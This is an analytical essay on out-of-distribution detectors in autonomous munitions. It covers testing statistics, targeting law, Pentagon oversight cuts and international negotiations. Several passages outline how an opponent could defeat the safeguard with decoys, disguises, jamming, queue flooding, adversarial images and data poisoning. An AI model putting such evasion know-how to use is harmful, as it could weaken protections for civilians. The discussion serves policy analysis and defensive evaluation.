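A good decoy tank gets past the OOD detector because it looks like the tanks in the training data, and the munition attacks it. In an open field the attacking army loses only a munition, but if the decoy is beside a house, the strike could kill people inside. A second sensor may help, for instance a thermal camera that can show when an inflatable tank has no warm engine. The opponent then has to build a more expensive decoy.

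An opponent who knows that the munition holds fire on unfamiliar objects can disguise real tanks to look unfamiliar. Russian crews in Ukraine have covered some tanks with large metal sheds to protect them from drones, and a tank covered this way may look nothing like the tanks in a training set, even if the crew didn't build the shed to fool a classifier. The disguise only has to raise the OOD score above the limit, which is likely to be easier than imitating a specific civilian vehicle.

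Suppose the munition attacks 84% of undisguised tanks but only 25% of disguised ones. If the opponent disguises half of its tanks, the share attacked falls from 84% to about 55%. The commander can partly restore that share by loosening the limit on unfamiliarity, but more harvesters and school buses would then pass the check too. The opponent can therefore weaken the protection of civilians without going near them, by giving the commander a reason to loosen the limit.

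An opponent can also attack the fallbacks. Jamming the radio link cuts the operator off from the munition. Placing many strange-looking objects in one area can fill the operator's queue with flagged pictures or keep the munitions circling until they run out of fuel. If a munition holds fire when its operator is overloaded, it remains safe for civilians but is easy to neutralize. Having it attack by default would make it harder to neutralize but much more dangerous.

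### Detectors against deliberate deception

Benchmark results are a poor guide to how a detector will perform against a deliberate opponent, because they average over many unfamiliar images, while the opponent will look for ones the detector misses. If each new decoy design independently had a 5% chance of getting past the detector, an opponent who tried 20 designs would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that worked.

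Researchers have also studied adversarial inputs, which are images altered to change a model's output. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. OOD detectors are vulnerable too, because most compute their scores from the same network as the classifier. Detectors that stopped known attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers knew how the detectors worked and designed images to fool both the detector and the classifier. Adding a detector makes the opponent's task harder, but it doesn't put a limit on what a well-informed opponent can do.

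Much of this research uses digital images that the attacker controls completely. A pattern on a real vehicle has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light and even when muddy, and the opponent may not know which model the munition carries. These difficulties offer some protection, but less if the opponent recovers an unexploded munition or watches which vehicles the munitions do and don't attack.

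Developers can respond by retraining on images of the new decoys and disguises. The directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". But the new images come from a battlefield that the opponent partly controls. ARI lists data poisoning, in which an opponent corrupts a model's training data, among the ways to exploit military AI. If analysts mislabel a decoy as a real tank and add its image to the training set, retraining will make the classifier more confident that the next such decoy is a tank.

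## Testing the safeguard before a weapon is fielded

Before an army fields the munition, testers have to estimate how often its OOD detector will miss an unfamiliar object. They can only test it with unfamiliar objects that somebody thought of and managed to photograph. A test with harvesters, bulldozers and fire engines shows only how the detector handles those vehicles. Objects missing from the test are often missing from the training set too, for the same reasons.

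Hodge and colleagues point out that a detector's measured performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar samples the testers choose. The uneven results of the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 are one example. Testers can't remove this problem, but they can work out how much a test proves and choose objects in ways that rely less on their own imagination.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure can show

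Suppose the army requires the munition to attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unfamiliar objects it encounters. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a weapon that only just misses the requirement to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, reaching the same conclusion takes about 4,700 trials, and if two fail, it takes about 6,300. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

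To pass reliably, a weapon has to be much better than the army requires. One that fails once in 3,000 encounters fails a third as often as the army allows, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

The number of trials can also be misleading. Each row below describes 3,000 trials without a failure:

| What the 3,000 trials were | Conclusion at 95% confidence |
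|---|---|
| 3,000 independent encounters with unfamiliar objects | Failure rate below 0.1% |
| 100 images of each of 30 unfamiliar vehicles, where all images of a vehicle give the same result | Failure rate below 9.5% |
| 3,000 ordinary encounters, 30 of them with unfamiliar objects | Failure rate below 9.5% on unfamiliar objects |
| 2,900 unfamiliar objects in summer and 100 in snow | Failure rate below 3% in snow |

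To show a rate below 0.1% in every combination of four seasons, three kinds of terrain and two cameras, testers would need about 3,000 trials for each of 24 combinations, or 72,000 in all.

Even that covers only the conditions and objects in the test. Suppose 2% of the unfamiliar objects in the munition's search area are kinds the testers left out. The detector might miss all of them, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.1%, or 21 times the limit. Further trials with the same kinds of object would not show whether the detector misses the kinds left out.

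Testers can at least estimate how large the gap is. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, published a formula in 1953 that divides the number of types that appear exactly once in a sample by the sample size. If analysts label 5,000 objects that fit none of the classifier's classes, and 100 of those are the only example of their type, then roughly 100 / 5,000, or 2%, of such objects belong to types the survey missed. The estimate doesn't identify those types, and it applies only to the area and season that the analysts surveyed.

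### Choosing what to test with

In a held-out class test, developers leave a class out of the training set and then check whether the detector flags it. The radar study that used three of MSTAR's ten vehicles as unfamiliar classes was a test of this kind. Developers can repeat the test with each class in turn, so the choice of unknowns depends less on anyone's judgment about what to test.

However, the number of classes limits what the test can prove. A thousand pictures of harvesters are good evidence about harvesters, but they count as only one example of a new kind of object. If a detector succeeds on all of 20 held-out classes, it could still fail on up to 14% of new kinds, and that figure holds only if the 20 are a random sample of what the weapon will encounter. Leaving out a class also means training a separate network, so the network in the test isn't the one in the weapon.

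Hodge and colleagues warn that a pretrained foundation model may already have learned from the objects a test treats as unfamiliar. Leaving bulldozers out of the munition's training set achieves little if its network has already trained on thousands of bulldozer photographs from the internet. The test would then overstate how well the safeguard detects a vehicle that enters service next year.

Testers can also create pictures of unfamiliar objects with an image generator and see which ones the detector fails to flag. But generators learn from existing image collections and may reproduce the gaps in those collections.

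Graded corruption tests add fog, blur or noise to images in steps. Their most useful result is whether the munition starts abstaining before its errors increase. If mistaken attacks start to rise at the third level of fog, the developers can improve the system or restrict it to clearer weather. The tests therefore help developers set the boundary of the operational design domain, but adding fog to a picture of a tank can't show how the munition will respond to a different kind of object, such as a harvester.

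To test a change of sensor or site, developers keep every image from one camera or region out of training. A random split isn't enough, because neighboring frames of the same video can end up in both the training and test sets. The sample size in these tests is closer to the number of sites than to the number of images. Testers learn most if they change one thing at a time before changing everything together. That sequence would have made the Air Force test that Simpson described easier to interpret.

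A red team deliberately tries to make a system fail. To fool the munition, it might use paint, nets, sheds and decoys. The team should know how the detector works, because a serious opponent may find out. A red team searches for failures instead of sampling typical encounters, so its results don't give a failure rate. If the team finds nothing in two weeks, the weapon may be robust, or the team may not have thought of the right tricks. Developers who fix a weakness by training on the team's disguises need new disguises for the next test.

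### OOD detection in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documents and test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers start with the hazards of the whole system, work out how each component could contribute to them, and set safety requirements for each component. Testers who are independent of the developers check the finished model against those requirements.

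For the munition, the main hazard is an attack on a protected vehicle or person. The detector contributes to this hazard when it passes an unfamiliar object to the classifier. Hodge and colleagues want the requirement on the detector to be measurable, because "a robust OOD detector" gives developers no specific goal. For example, the detector might have to pass at least 95% of familiar vehicles and fail to flag at most 10% of the unfamiliar objects in a named test set. Naming the set lets a reviewer object if it contains no farm machinery, for instance.

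OOD detection can supply evidence for the safety case before release. Flagged images point to gaps in the training data, and engineers can either fill those gaps or narrow the operational design domain to exclude them. The detector's accuracy can also be a criterion for accepting the software.

In use, the detector serves as a run-time monitor, checking whether inputs still resemble those assumed in the safety case. One strange object should trigger the munition's fallback. A steady rise in flags over several weeks suggests that the environment has changed, and the developers may then need to retrain the model and revise the safety case. After retraining, they also need to repeat the tests, because Rainey's team found that networks differing only in their random starting weights could have very different accuracy at a new angle.

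The detector's log contains only the images it flagged. If the detector misses every harvester, none will appear in the log, which may then look reassuring. Reviewers therefore also need to label a random sample of the images the detector passed.

Hodge and colleagues criticize researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A system that performs correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%. An unfamiliar input also isn't necessarily dangerous. In one of their examples, a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones, so a detector that reacts to the ceiling color will stop the robot unnecessarily.

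Redundant monitoring gives much less protection if both checks fail on the same objects. Suppose the detector misses 20% of harvesters and the classifier confidently labels 10% of harvesters as tanks. If these failures are independent, the munition attacks 2% of harvesters. If the detector misses every harvester that the classifier gets wrong, the munition attacks 10%. Testers should therefore measure how often both checks fail together. A detector that uses the classifier's features is efficient, but its performance depends closely on the classifier's, so a separate model may be the better second check.

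The safety case should also cover the detector's running time. Few papers report it, and even fewer give the longest it could be. A munition that must make its last check two seconds before impact needs a guaranteed maximum, because a correct warning that arrives a second late is useless.

### A guarantee for detecting new categories

Engineers can get a narrower guarantee for a detector if they have data from the place where the system will work, though no detector can be guaranteed against every possible kind of unfamiliar object. Si Liu, Risheek Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) proved such a guarantee in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the result holds with high probability and up to a small error.

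Their method needs a clean set of familiar images and an unlabelled mixed set from the place of use. A share α of the mixed set belongs to new categories. Engineers don't need to know which images those are, but they must know α or an upper limit on it. At any threshold, the share of the mixed set that the detector flags comes partly from familiar objects and partly from new ones, so

share of new objects flagged = [share of mixed set flagged − (1 − α) × share of clean set flagged] / α

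Suppose α is 10%, and the detector flags 5% of the clean set and 12% of the mixed set. It then catches an estimated (0.12 − 0.9 × 0.05) / 0.1 = 75% of the new objects. If the target is 90%, the engineer tightens the threshold until the estimate reaches 90%.

The estimate is sensitive to chance. If the detector had flagged 13% of the mixed set instead of 12%, the result would have been 85%. To guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, that the true detection rate is no more than ε below the target, the theorem asks for this many images in each set:

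n > ½ × ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1 / ε²) × [(2 − α) / α]²

The guarantee requires about 315,000 images in each set when α is 10% and δ and ε are both 0.05, and about 35 million when α is 1%. These are worst-case figures. Smaller samples may work well in practice, but the guarantee would not cover them.

The familiar objects in the mixed set must also look like those in the clean set, so the method fails under covariate shift. Suppose the clean images come from summer and the mixed ones from winter. Snow makes the detector flag 12% of familiar vehicles instead of 5%, and it catches only 30% of new objects. It will then flag 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 30% = 13.8% of the mixed set. The formula counts the extra flags as detections of new objects and gives a detection rate of 93% instead of 30%.

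The theorem also does not limit false alarms. A detector with useless scores can reach its required detection rate by flagging almost everything, so the munition almost never fires. The method is still attractive for a slow campaign in an area that reconnaissance aircraft have photographed thoroughly. It is much less suited to a sudden war, or to an opponent who brings out new decoys after the aircraft have left.

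### American test tools and institutions

DataEval is an open-source library for checking the data used to train and test models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has funded its development. Its documentation page *Out of distribution data* describes two kinds of detector familiar from research, one based on reconstruction error and the other on distance to the nearest neighbors in feature space. In the documentation's example, the nearest-neighbor detector takes the average distance to 10 neighbors and sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the reference data.

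Before a mission, a tester could run images from a new region through DataEval to find out how many are unlike the training set. This is an easy way to get a useful warning, but it has the same weaknesses as the methods DataEval uses.

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation focuses on the people who use a system. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched it in 2023. Its goal, calibrated trust, is for operators to trust a system about as much as its reliability justifies. For the munition, this would mean testing both whether a flag is correct and whether operators take it seriously.

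The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that the Air Force's existing test methods "do not translate directly" to AI. The committee distinguished an AI element, such as a target detector, from a system in which a person and a machine share a task. Testers can examine the element in isolation, but mismatches between people and machines are hard to anticipate and simulate. Testing a munition that sends doubtful images to an operator involves both the detector and the way the operator and machine work together.

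The committee mainly asked how to achieve sufficient confidence in an AI-enabled system. It answered that the amount of testing depends on context, including urgency, risk and the required level of reliability, and that end users should have as much say in it as developers. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves each program to choose its own failure rate. The committee also found that, with the possible exception of classified programs, the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programs, so its testers had little experience with it.

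### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs the office Congress created in 1983 to judge independently whether American weapons work as intended before troops receive them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian positions from 126 to 30, projecting savings of $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the 126 positions were filled. The number of filled positions had recovered to 45 by January 2026.

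The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The office's staff told the auditors that they had more programs to cover, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

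The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and that as of February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs in a fast-track process for fielding new capabilities. A munition that an army developed through that process could easily escape the office's review.

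GAO identified a risk but did not confirm that any weapon had reached troops with an undetected problem. Outsiders now have less chance of finding such a problem. In a letter released in August, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the resulting demands from Congress for an explanation. The removed reports rarely established how a classifier would behave on unfamiliar images, but they were one of the few places where the public could read an independent judgment of a weapon.

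### Who evaluates military AI

The CDAO has its own staff for what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, a set of principles and practices for making AI safe and trustworthy. That staff is small too, with three of its 10 authorized positions filled as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department counted 378 uses of AI that month, according to GAO's October audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors recommended that the CDAO address its staffing needs and define who is responsible for resolving Responsible AI problems.

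GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and most military AI doesn't select targets, but a safety case can't rely on a run-time monitor if nobody knows whether the system has one.

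The pressure to deploy has grown. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026), who work on AI policy, describe a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that created a board that can waive testing requirements not set in law. The strategy also calls for the department to adopt the most advanced general-purpose models within 30 days of release. They argue that no Pentagon office can independently evaluate such models on the scale required, and that the department relies on vendors' own benchmarks.

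Their argument is mainly about generative AI, which is harder to evaluate than a classifier that stays fixed after testing, but it also applies to target recognition. They report that the 2024 accuracy figures for Maven and for human analysts came from the same evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which makes the comparison fairer than it first appears. The department has no independent way to measure whether the gap has since narrowed.

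Congress's defense policy act for fiscal year 2026 authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight subcommittee for AI. As of August 2026, the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent test centers at universities and federally funded research centers. The test centers would compare the performance of automated target recognition with that of human analysts on classified data, and repeat the tests for each new version.

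## Legal doubt and machine uncertainty

Testers can estimate how often the munition attacks the wrong kind of object, but no error rate separates lawful attacks from unlawful ones. International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, has rules for attackers who are unsure of their target. Diplomats wrote those rules in the 1970s for human commanders. Lawyers disagree about how the rules apply when a commander launches a weapon and its software picks the target an hour later.

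### The rule of doubt and who it binds

Three articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, matter most here:

- Article 50(1) concerns people. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one.
- Article 52(3) concerns objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt whether the enemy is using one for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.
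- Article 57 concerns precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

Articles 50(1) and 52(3) set out the rule of doubt. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a bus qualifies by its use while it carries soldiers to the front. The bus becomes a civilian object again when it goes back to carrying children.

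The wording of Article 52(3) covers the harvester but not an armored vehicle of uncertain ownership. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other objects, especially those whose status depends on their use.

The Protocol binds the more than 170 states that have ratified it, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not ratified it, but they must still follow customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as legally required. In his Lieber Institute article, Trumbull notes that the United States treats two of the Protocol's main principles as custom. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared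 with the military advantage. States agree less about whether custom also includes a presumption of civilian status.

### How much doubt is too much

The Protocol does not state how strong a doubt has to be. According to Schmitt and Schauss, some of the delegates who drafted Article 50 wanted a sharper presumption that soldiers could understand more easily, while others defended the draft.

Several states have since narrowed the rule by interpretation. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only to substantial doubt that remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. France made a similar declaration about the safety of its forces.

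The United States went further for many years. Its Law of War Manual, the Defense Department's legal guide for the armed forces, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The department reversed this position in July 2023, and the revised manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates they are military objectives.

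The change matters most when an attacker has almost no evidence, because it sets the default. If a harvester triggers an OOD flag, the classifier's "97% tank" is probably worthless as evidence. If the commander has no other information about the vehicle, under the 2023 text it is a protected object. But the text doesn't define how much information is enough to indicate a military objective, so a commander could still accept fairly weak evidence in good faith. The 2016 edition, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, stressed that the importance of prevailing often justifies acting on limited information.

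### Schmitt and Schauss against a single threshold

Schmitt and Schauss argue that the law contains no number that an engineer could put in the munition's release rule. They point out that soldiers have always attacked lawfully despite some doubt, so the Protocol can't require certainty. They also reject the common assumption that an attacker must reach the same level of certainty in every situation. In their view, that assumption neither describes how militaries choose targets nor strikes the right balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

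Their examples show how varied the doubts can be. An infrared image may show a military vehicle or a civilian one. Somebody digging beside a road may be planting a bomb or doing something harmless. A house that once held weapons may be empty now. Destroying a remote bridge may have no real effect on the enemy, in which case the bridge isn't a military objective even if enemy troops will cross it. A classifier might reduce the doubt about the infrared image, but it would help little with the doubt about what destroying the bridge would achieve.

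They propose weighing several factors together for each of three tasks: confirming a target, judging proportionality and taking precautions. They write the factors as formulas to show how each depends on the others, but warn against using the formulas to calculate an answer. They call their ideas tentative and leave the judgment to a reasonable commander.

Chow's rule has some of the flexibility Schmitt and Schauss want, because its threshold changes with the consequences of each mistake. But any sliding scale could permit an attack despite serious doubt about the target. A commander might judge that sparing a missile launcher about to fire on a city would be as bad as striking a protected vehicle. The threshold would then drop to 0.5, and the munition could attack a vehicle that was almost as likely to be a fire engine as a launcher. That is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian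 status. Schmitt and Schauss expressly decline to evaluate standards such as "more likely than not", so their article doesn't settle the case.

### The ICRC's position

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks in an attack. But in its October 2025 position paper, it insists that humans must determine whether the attack is lawful and judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. It argues that assessments of doubt about people are contextual and qualitative, so developers cannot reduce them to numerical values in a target profile.

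When a human makes that determination depends on when the attack begins, which lawyers disagree about. The ICRC considers each strike a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. Before launching the munition, the commander must therefore assess every strike it could make across the whole search area and flight, including reasonably foreseeable changes. This is feasible only with tight limits on the area, the time and the types of target.

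On the alternative reading, the attack begins when the munition selects a vehicle. There may be no human watching at that moment to have a doubt or resolve it. The ICRC's reading avoids this gap and gives OOD detection a clear role. A detector that reliably stops attacks on unfamiliar objects removes some of the possible strikes a commander has to assess. If the detector is unreliable, it removes very few, because the commander still has to consider the harvesters it misses.

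The ICRC also argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful, if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. It compares using such a weapon to firing blind. Many neural networks are opaque in this sense. Testing can make a network's behavior predictable within its operational design domain even when nobody can explain an individual output, but the ICRC's wording leaves unclear whether such predictability would be enough.

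Trumbull is more permissive. He points out that circumstances can also change while a conventional long-range missile is in flight, and that the law requires reasonable, good-faith assessments, not certainty. The ICRC would not dispute that principle, but they disagree about how much a commander can reasonably foresee about a weapon that chooses among targets hours after launch. The ICRC's interpretation is influential but doesn't bind states.

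### Can a confidence score stand for doubt?

A confidence score describes how strongly an image resembles one known class compared with the others. Legal status often depends on facts that the image doesn't contain:

| Target | What a classifier can recognize | What else its legal status can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Hull, turret, engine heat | Whose tank it is, and whether destroying it offers any advantage |
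| Bus | Size, windows, color | Whether it is carrying soldiers now |
| House | Roof, walls, layout | Whether the enemy stores weapons there now |
| Soldier | Uniform, rifle, posture | Whether the soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight |

Suppose the munition's 97% confidence in "tank" is perfectly calibrated, but one in ten tanks in the area is a captured vehicle that friendly troops now drive. The probability that the target is an enemy tank is 0.97 × 0.9, or about 87%. A confidence limit of 95% would still allow the attack. The gap is much larger for a bus. If the classifier's confidence in "bus" is 99%, and 3% of buses in the area are carrying soldiers, the probability that the target is a military objective is about 3%.

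Developers could try to close the gap by training on legal status instead of type, with labels such as "bus carrying soldiers". If buses carrying soldiers look the same from above as other buses, a well-calibrated classifier would give every bus a probability of about 3% of carrying soldiers, and the munition would rightly attack none of them. But the 3% would be correct only for the place and time the training images came from. Military use of buses might be far more common in another town, or might end overnight. Developers would also need someone to find out what each bus in the training set was being used for.

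The difficulty is worse with people. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it may make similar movements. States also disagree about the white flag, which Belgium and France treat as a sign of surrender and Canada and the United States treat as a request to negotiate. An OOD detector might flag a strange gesture, and holding fire would then protect a soldier whom the classifier had misread. But the detector might not flag an unconscious soldier lying face down, because he may look like soldiers in the training set who were lying down to shoot.

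The rule of doubt also protects each person and each object separately, so a good average does not resolve a specific reason for doubting one target. If the munitions make 20 strikes, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 95%, the chance that at least one strike is a mistake is 64%, assuming the errors are independent. However, armies lawfully use guided bombs that sometimes miss, and a commander can reasonably consider a tested error rate before launch.

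Scores are therefore much more useful for raising doubt than for removing it. Low confidence or a high OOD score is a good reason to hold fire, and abstention then produces the result that the presumption requires. High confidence is useful evidence that a tank is a lawful target, because a tank's status rarely changes, but it is almost no evidence that a particular bus is one.

It is harder to say whether the law requires an OOD detector. The argument that it does rests on the duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify a target. If developers can add a detector cheaply and it stops a good share of mistaken attacks, leaving it out is hard to defend. But the duty falls on people who plan or decide on attacks, and they may have better ways to verify targets. A commander with recent photographs of an area that contains only enemy armor may have done enough without a detector. Programming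 a munition to ignore its detector's flags would be much harder to justify than leaving the detector out.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies when it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military objective, but a commander who has lost contact with the munition has no way to learn this. A weapon that abstains can serve part of the rule's purpose, but it can't fulfil the legal duty, because humanitarian law puts obligations on people and states.

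### The school in Minab

The February 2026 strike on the school in Minab shows that an attack can go wrong even when no image is unfamiliar. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an estimated 120 children were killed. US investigators believed American forces were likely responsible.

The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become an elementary school. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the imagery was seven years old, according to the New York Times. The database dates from the 1980s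 and relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late.

Under American doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike, and the school's coordinates existed before launch, so an autonomous weapon did not choose this target. The Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's Claude model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but The Decoder does not report whether the school was one of them. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence.

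An OOD detector would probably not have helped. Suppose a weapon had flown over Minab with a camera and a classifier for military buildings. The detector's training images would have included many ordinary buildings, so it would not have flagged the school as unusual. If the developers had taken their labels from the outdated database, the school could have been in the training set, labeled as a naval facility. A test using the same labels would then have counted an attack on it as correct.

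Other checks could have raised the alarm. Software could compare old and new pictures of a site and report what has changed. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag conflicts for a human to review. Both methods detect disagreement between records of the same place, whereas an OOD detector flags images unlike those in its training data.

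Article 52(3) names schools among its examples, but its rule of doubt is of limited use when attackers feel certain of their target. Commanders who trusted the database would have believed they were striking a naval facility. The duty to verify is more relevant because it applies whether or not they felt unsure. Trumbull describes the legal standard as what attackers know or reasonably should know, and a warning had been in another American system since 2019. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, though this is a professional judgment and not a legal finding. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Protocol, so a legal case would have to rest on customary law.

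### Draft international rules

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December by the CCW's expert group, has a clause on deactivation that is its closest match to the munition's fallback. The clause provides that states "should" ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself, or both.

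That clause does not require a weapon to hold fire when its classifier is unsure. A munition designed to destroy itself when its fuel runs out could satisfy it, even if the munition mistook a harvester for a target with 97% confidence and attacked it. Other parts of the draft would prohibit weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, and would call for tests that include realistic simulations. A state could try to meet these standards with an OOD detector, but it could also rely on a small search area and a short mission.

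By July 2026 the draft had become more demanding. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". Such tests would almost certainly involve distribution shift. The ICRC wanted two more rules: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a limit to objects that are military by nature. To illustrate the second, it described a bus that carries soldiers but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Limiting targets to tanks, radars and warships would avoid much of this problem, which confidence scores can't solve.

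The United States and Russia weakened the text on the last day of the September session, spending nearly 15 hours on revisions. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" and a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The revisions also removed references to explainability and traceability. This account comes from IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. The text still treats human judgment and control as necessary for complying with the law. IANS doesn't list the deactivation clause among the deletions, so it is unclear whether it survived unchanged.

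The Dutch foreign minister said that 128 countries agreed to the result, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but some of them agreed to very little. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the final day, Turkey accepts the report on the understanding that it creates no new obligations and that even provisions with the word "must" only restate each state's existing duties. Turkey added that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

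The chair also clarified that the text's characterization covers systems that choose their own targets within a category, such as the munition searching for any tank. The characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that this could bring sensors and software elsewhere in a network under Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. If so, lawyers might have to examine an OOD detector even when it runs on a separate computer.

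The treaty's review conference in November 2026 could have turned the text into a mandate for binding rules. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, who favors a treaty, at about 2:00 a.m. on 21 November states were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms, and by 3:30 the proposal contained neither. States agreed instead to elaborate an instrument by consensus, which lets any state block making it binding.

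No international rule specific to autonomous weapons requires them to hold fire when uncertain, and the CCW is unlikely to produce one soon. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. For now, autonomous weapons are subject to the general rules on doubt and verification and to national policies such as Directive 3000.09. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September.

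## Whether reliable abstention is a moral condition for autonomous weapons

Morality may require an autonomous weapon to abstain on unfamiliar objects even where the law does not. One argument that it does starts from three premises:

1. A person may use lethal force only with a justified belief that the target is a legitimate one.
2. A weapon that can't detect its own ignorance gives nobody a justified belief about objects beyond its training.
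3. War confronts weapons with such objects.

If all three premises are true, the weapon must not act alone in situations its training didn't cover, and reliable abstention is a precondition for autonomy there. When the munition labels a harvester "tank" with 97% confidence, and the system doesn't detect that harvesters were absent from its training, nobody has a good reason to believe that the object is a tank. The argument doesn't show that autonomous weapons are wrong in general. Their defenders can dispute the first two premises, or accept them and avoid the third by choosing carefully where the weapon operates.

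### Justified belief about a target

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies the philosophy of knowledge to weapons. On the traditional account, soldiers know that someone is a civilian if they believe it, have good grounds for it, and are right. But they can meet all three conditions and still be right only by luck. In one of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank aims at a building, and a usually reliable data feed warns that civilians are walking past it. An enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there. The philosopher Robert Nozick would deny that the soldier knows this, because the belief doesn't track the facts. The soldier would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty.

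An ordinary classifier can fail the tracking test in the same way. Suppose the munition meets an enemy tank unlike any in its training set and labels it "tank" because it has tracks. The label is correct, but the munition would have labeled a tracked harvester "tank" for the same reason. An OOD detector that flagged both vehicles would spare a valid target, but it would also prevent an attack that was right only by luck.

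Devitt compares weapons that act only on knowledge with systems that act on rational belief, which can fall short of knowledge. Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, is in the first group. It checks whether an object is approaching, can maneuver to hit the ship, and is moving at a speed within set limits. A supply vehicle that steers around obstacles it can't fully predict acts on rational belief. Devitt favors combining the two, so that a drone may navigate on rational belief but must have knowledge before it targets anything with lethal intent.

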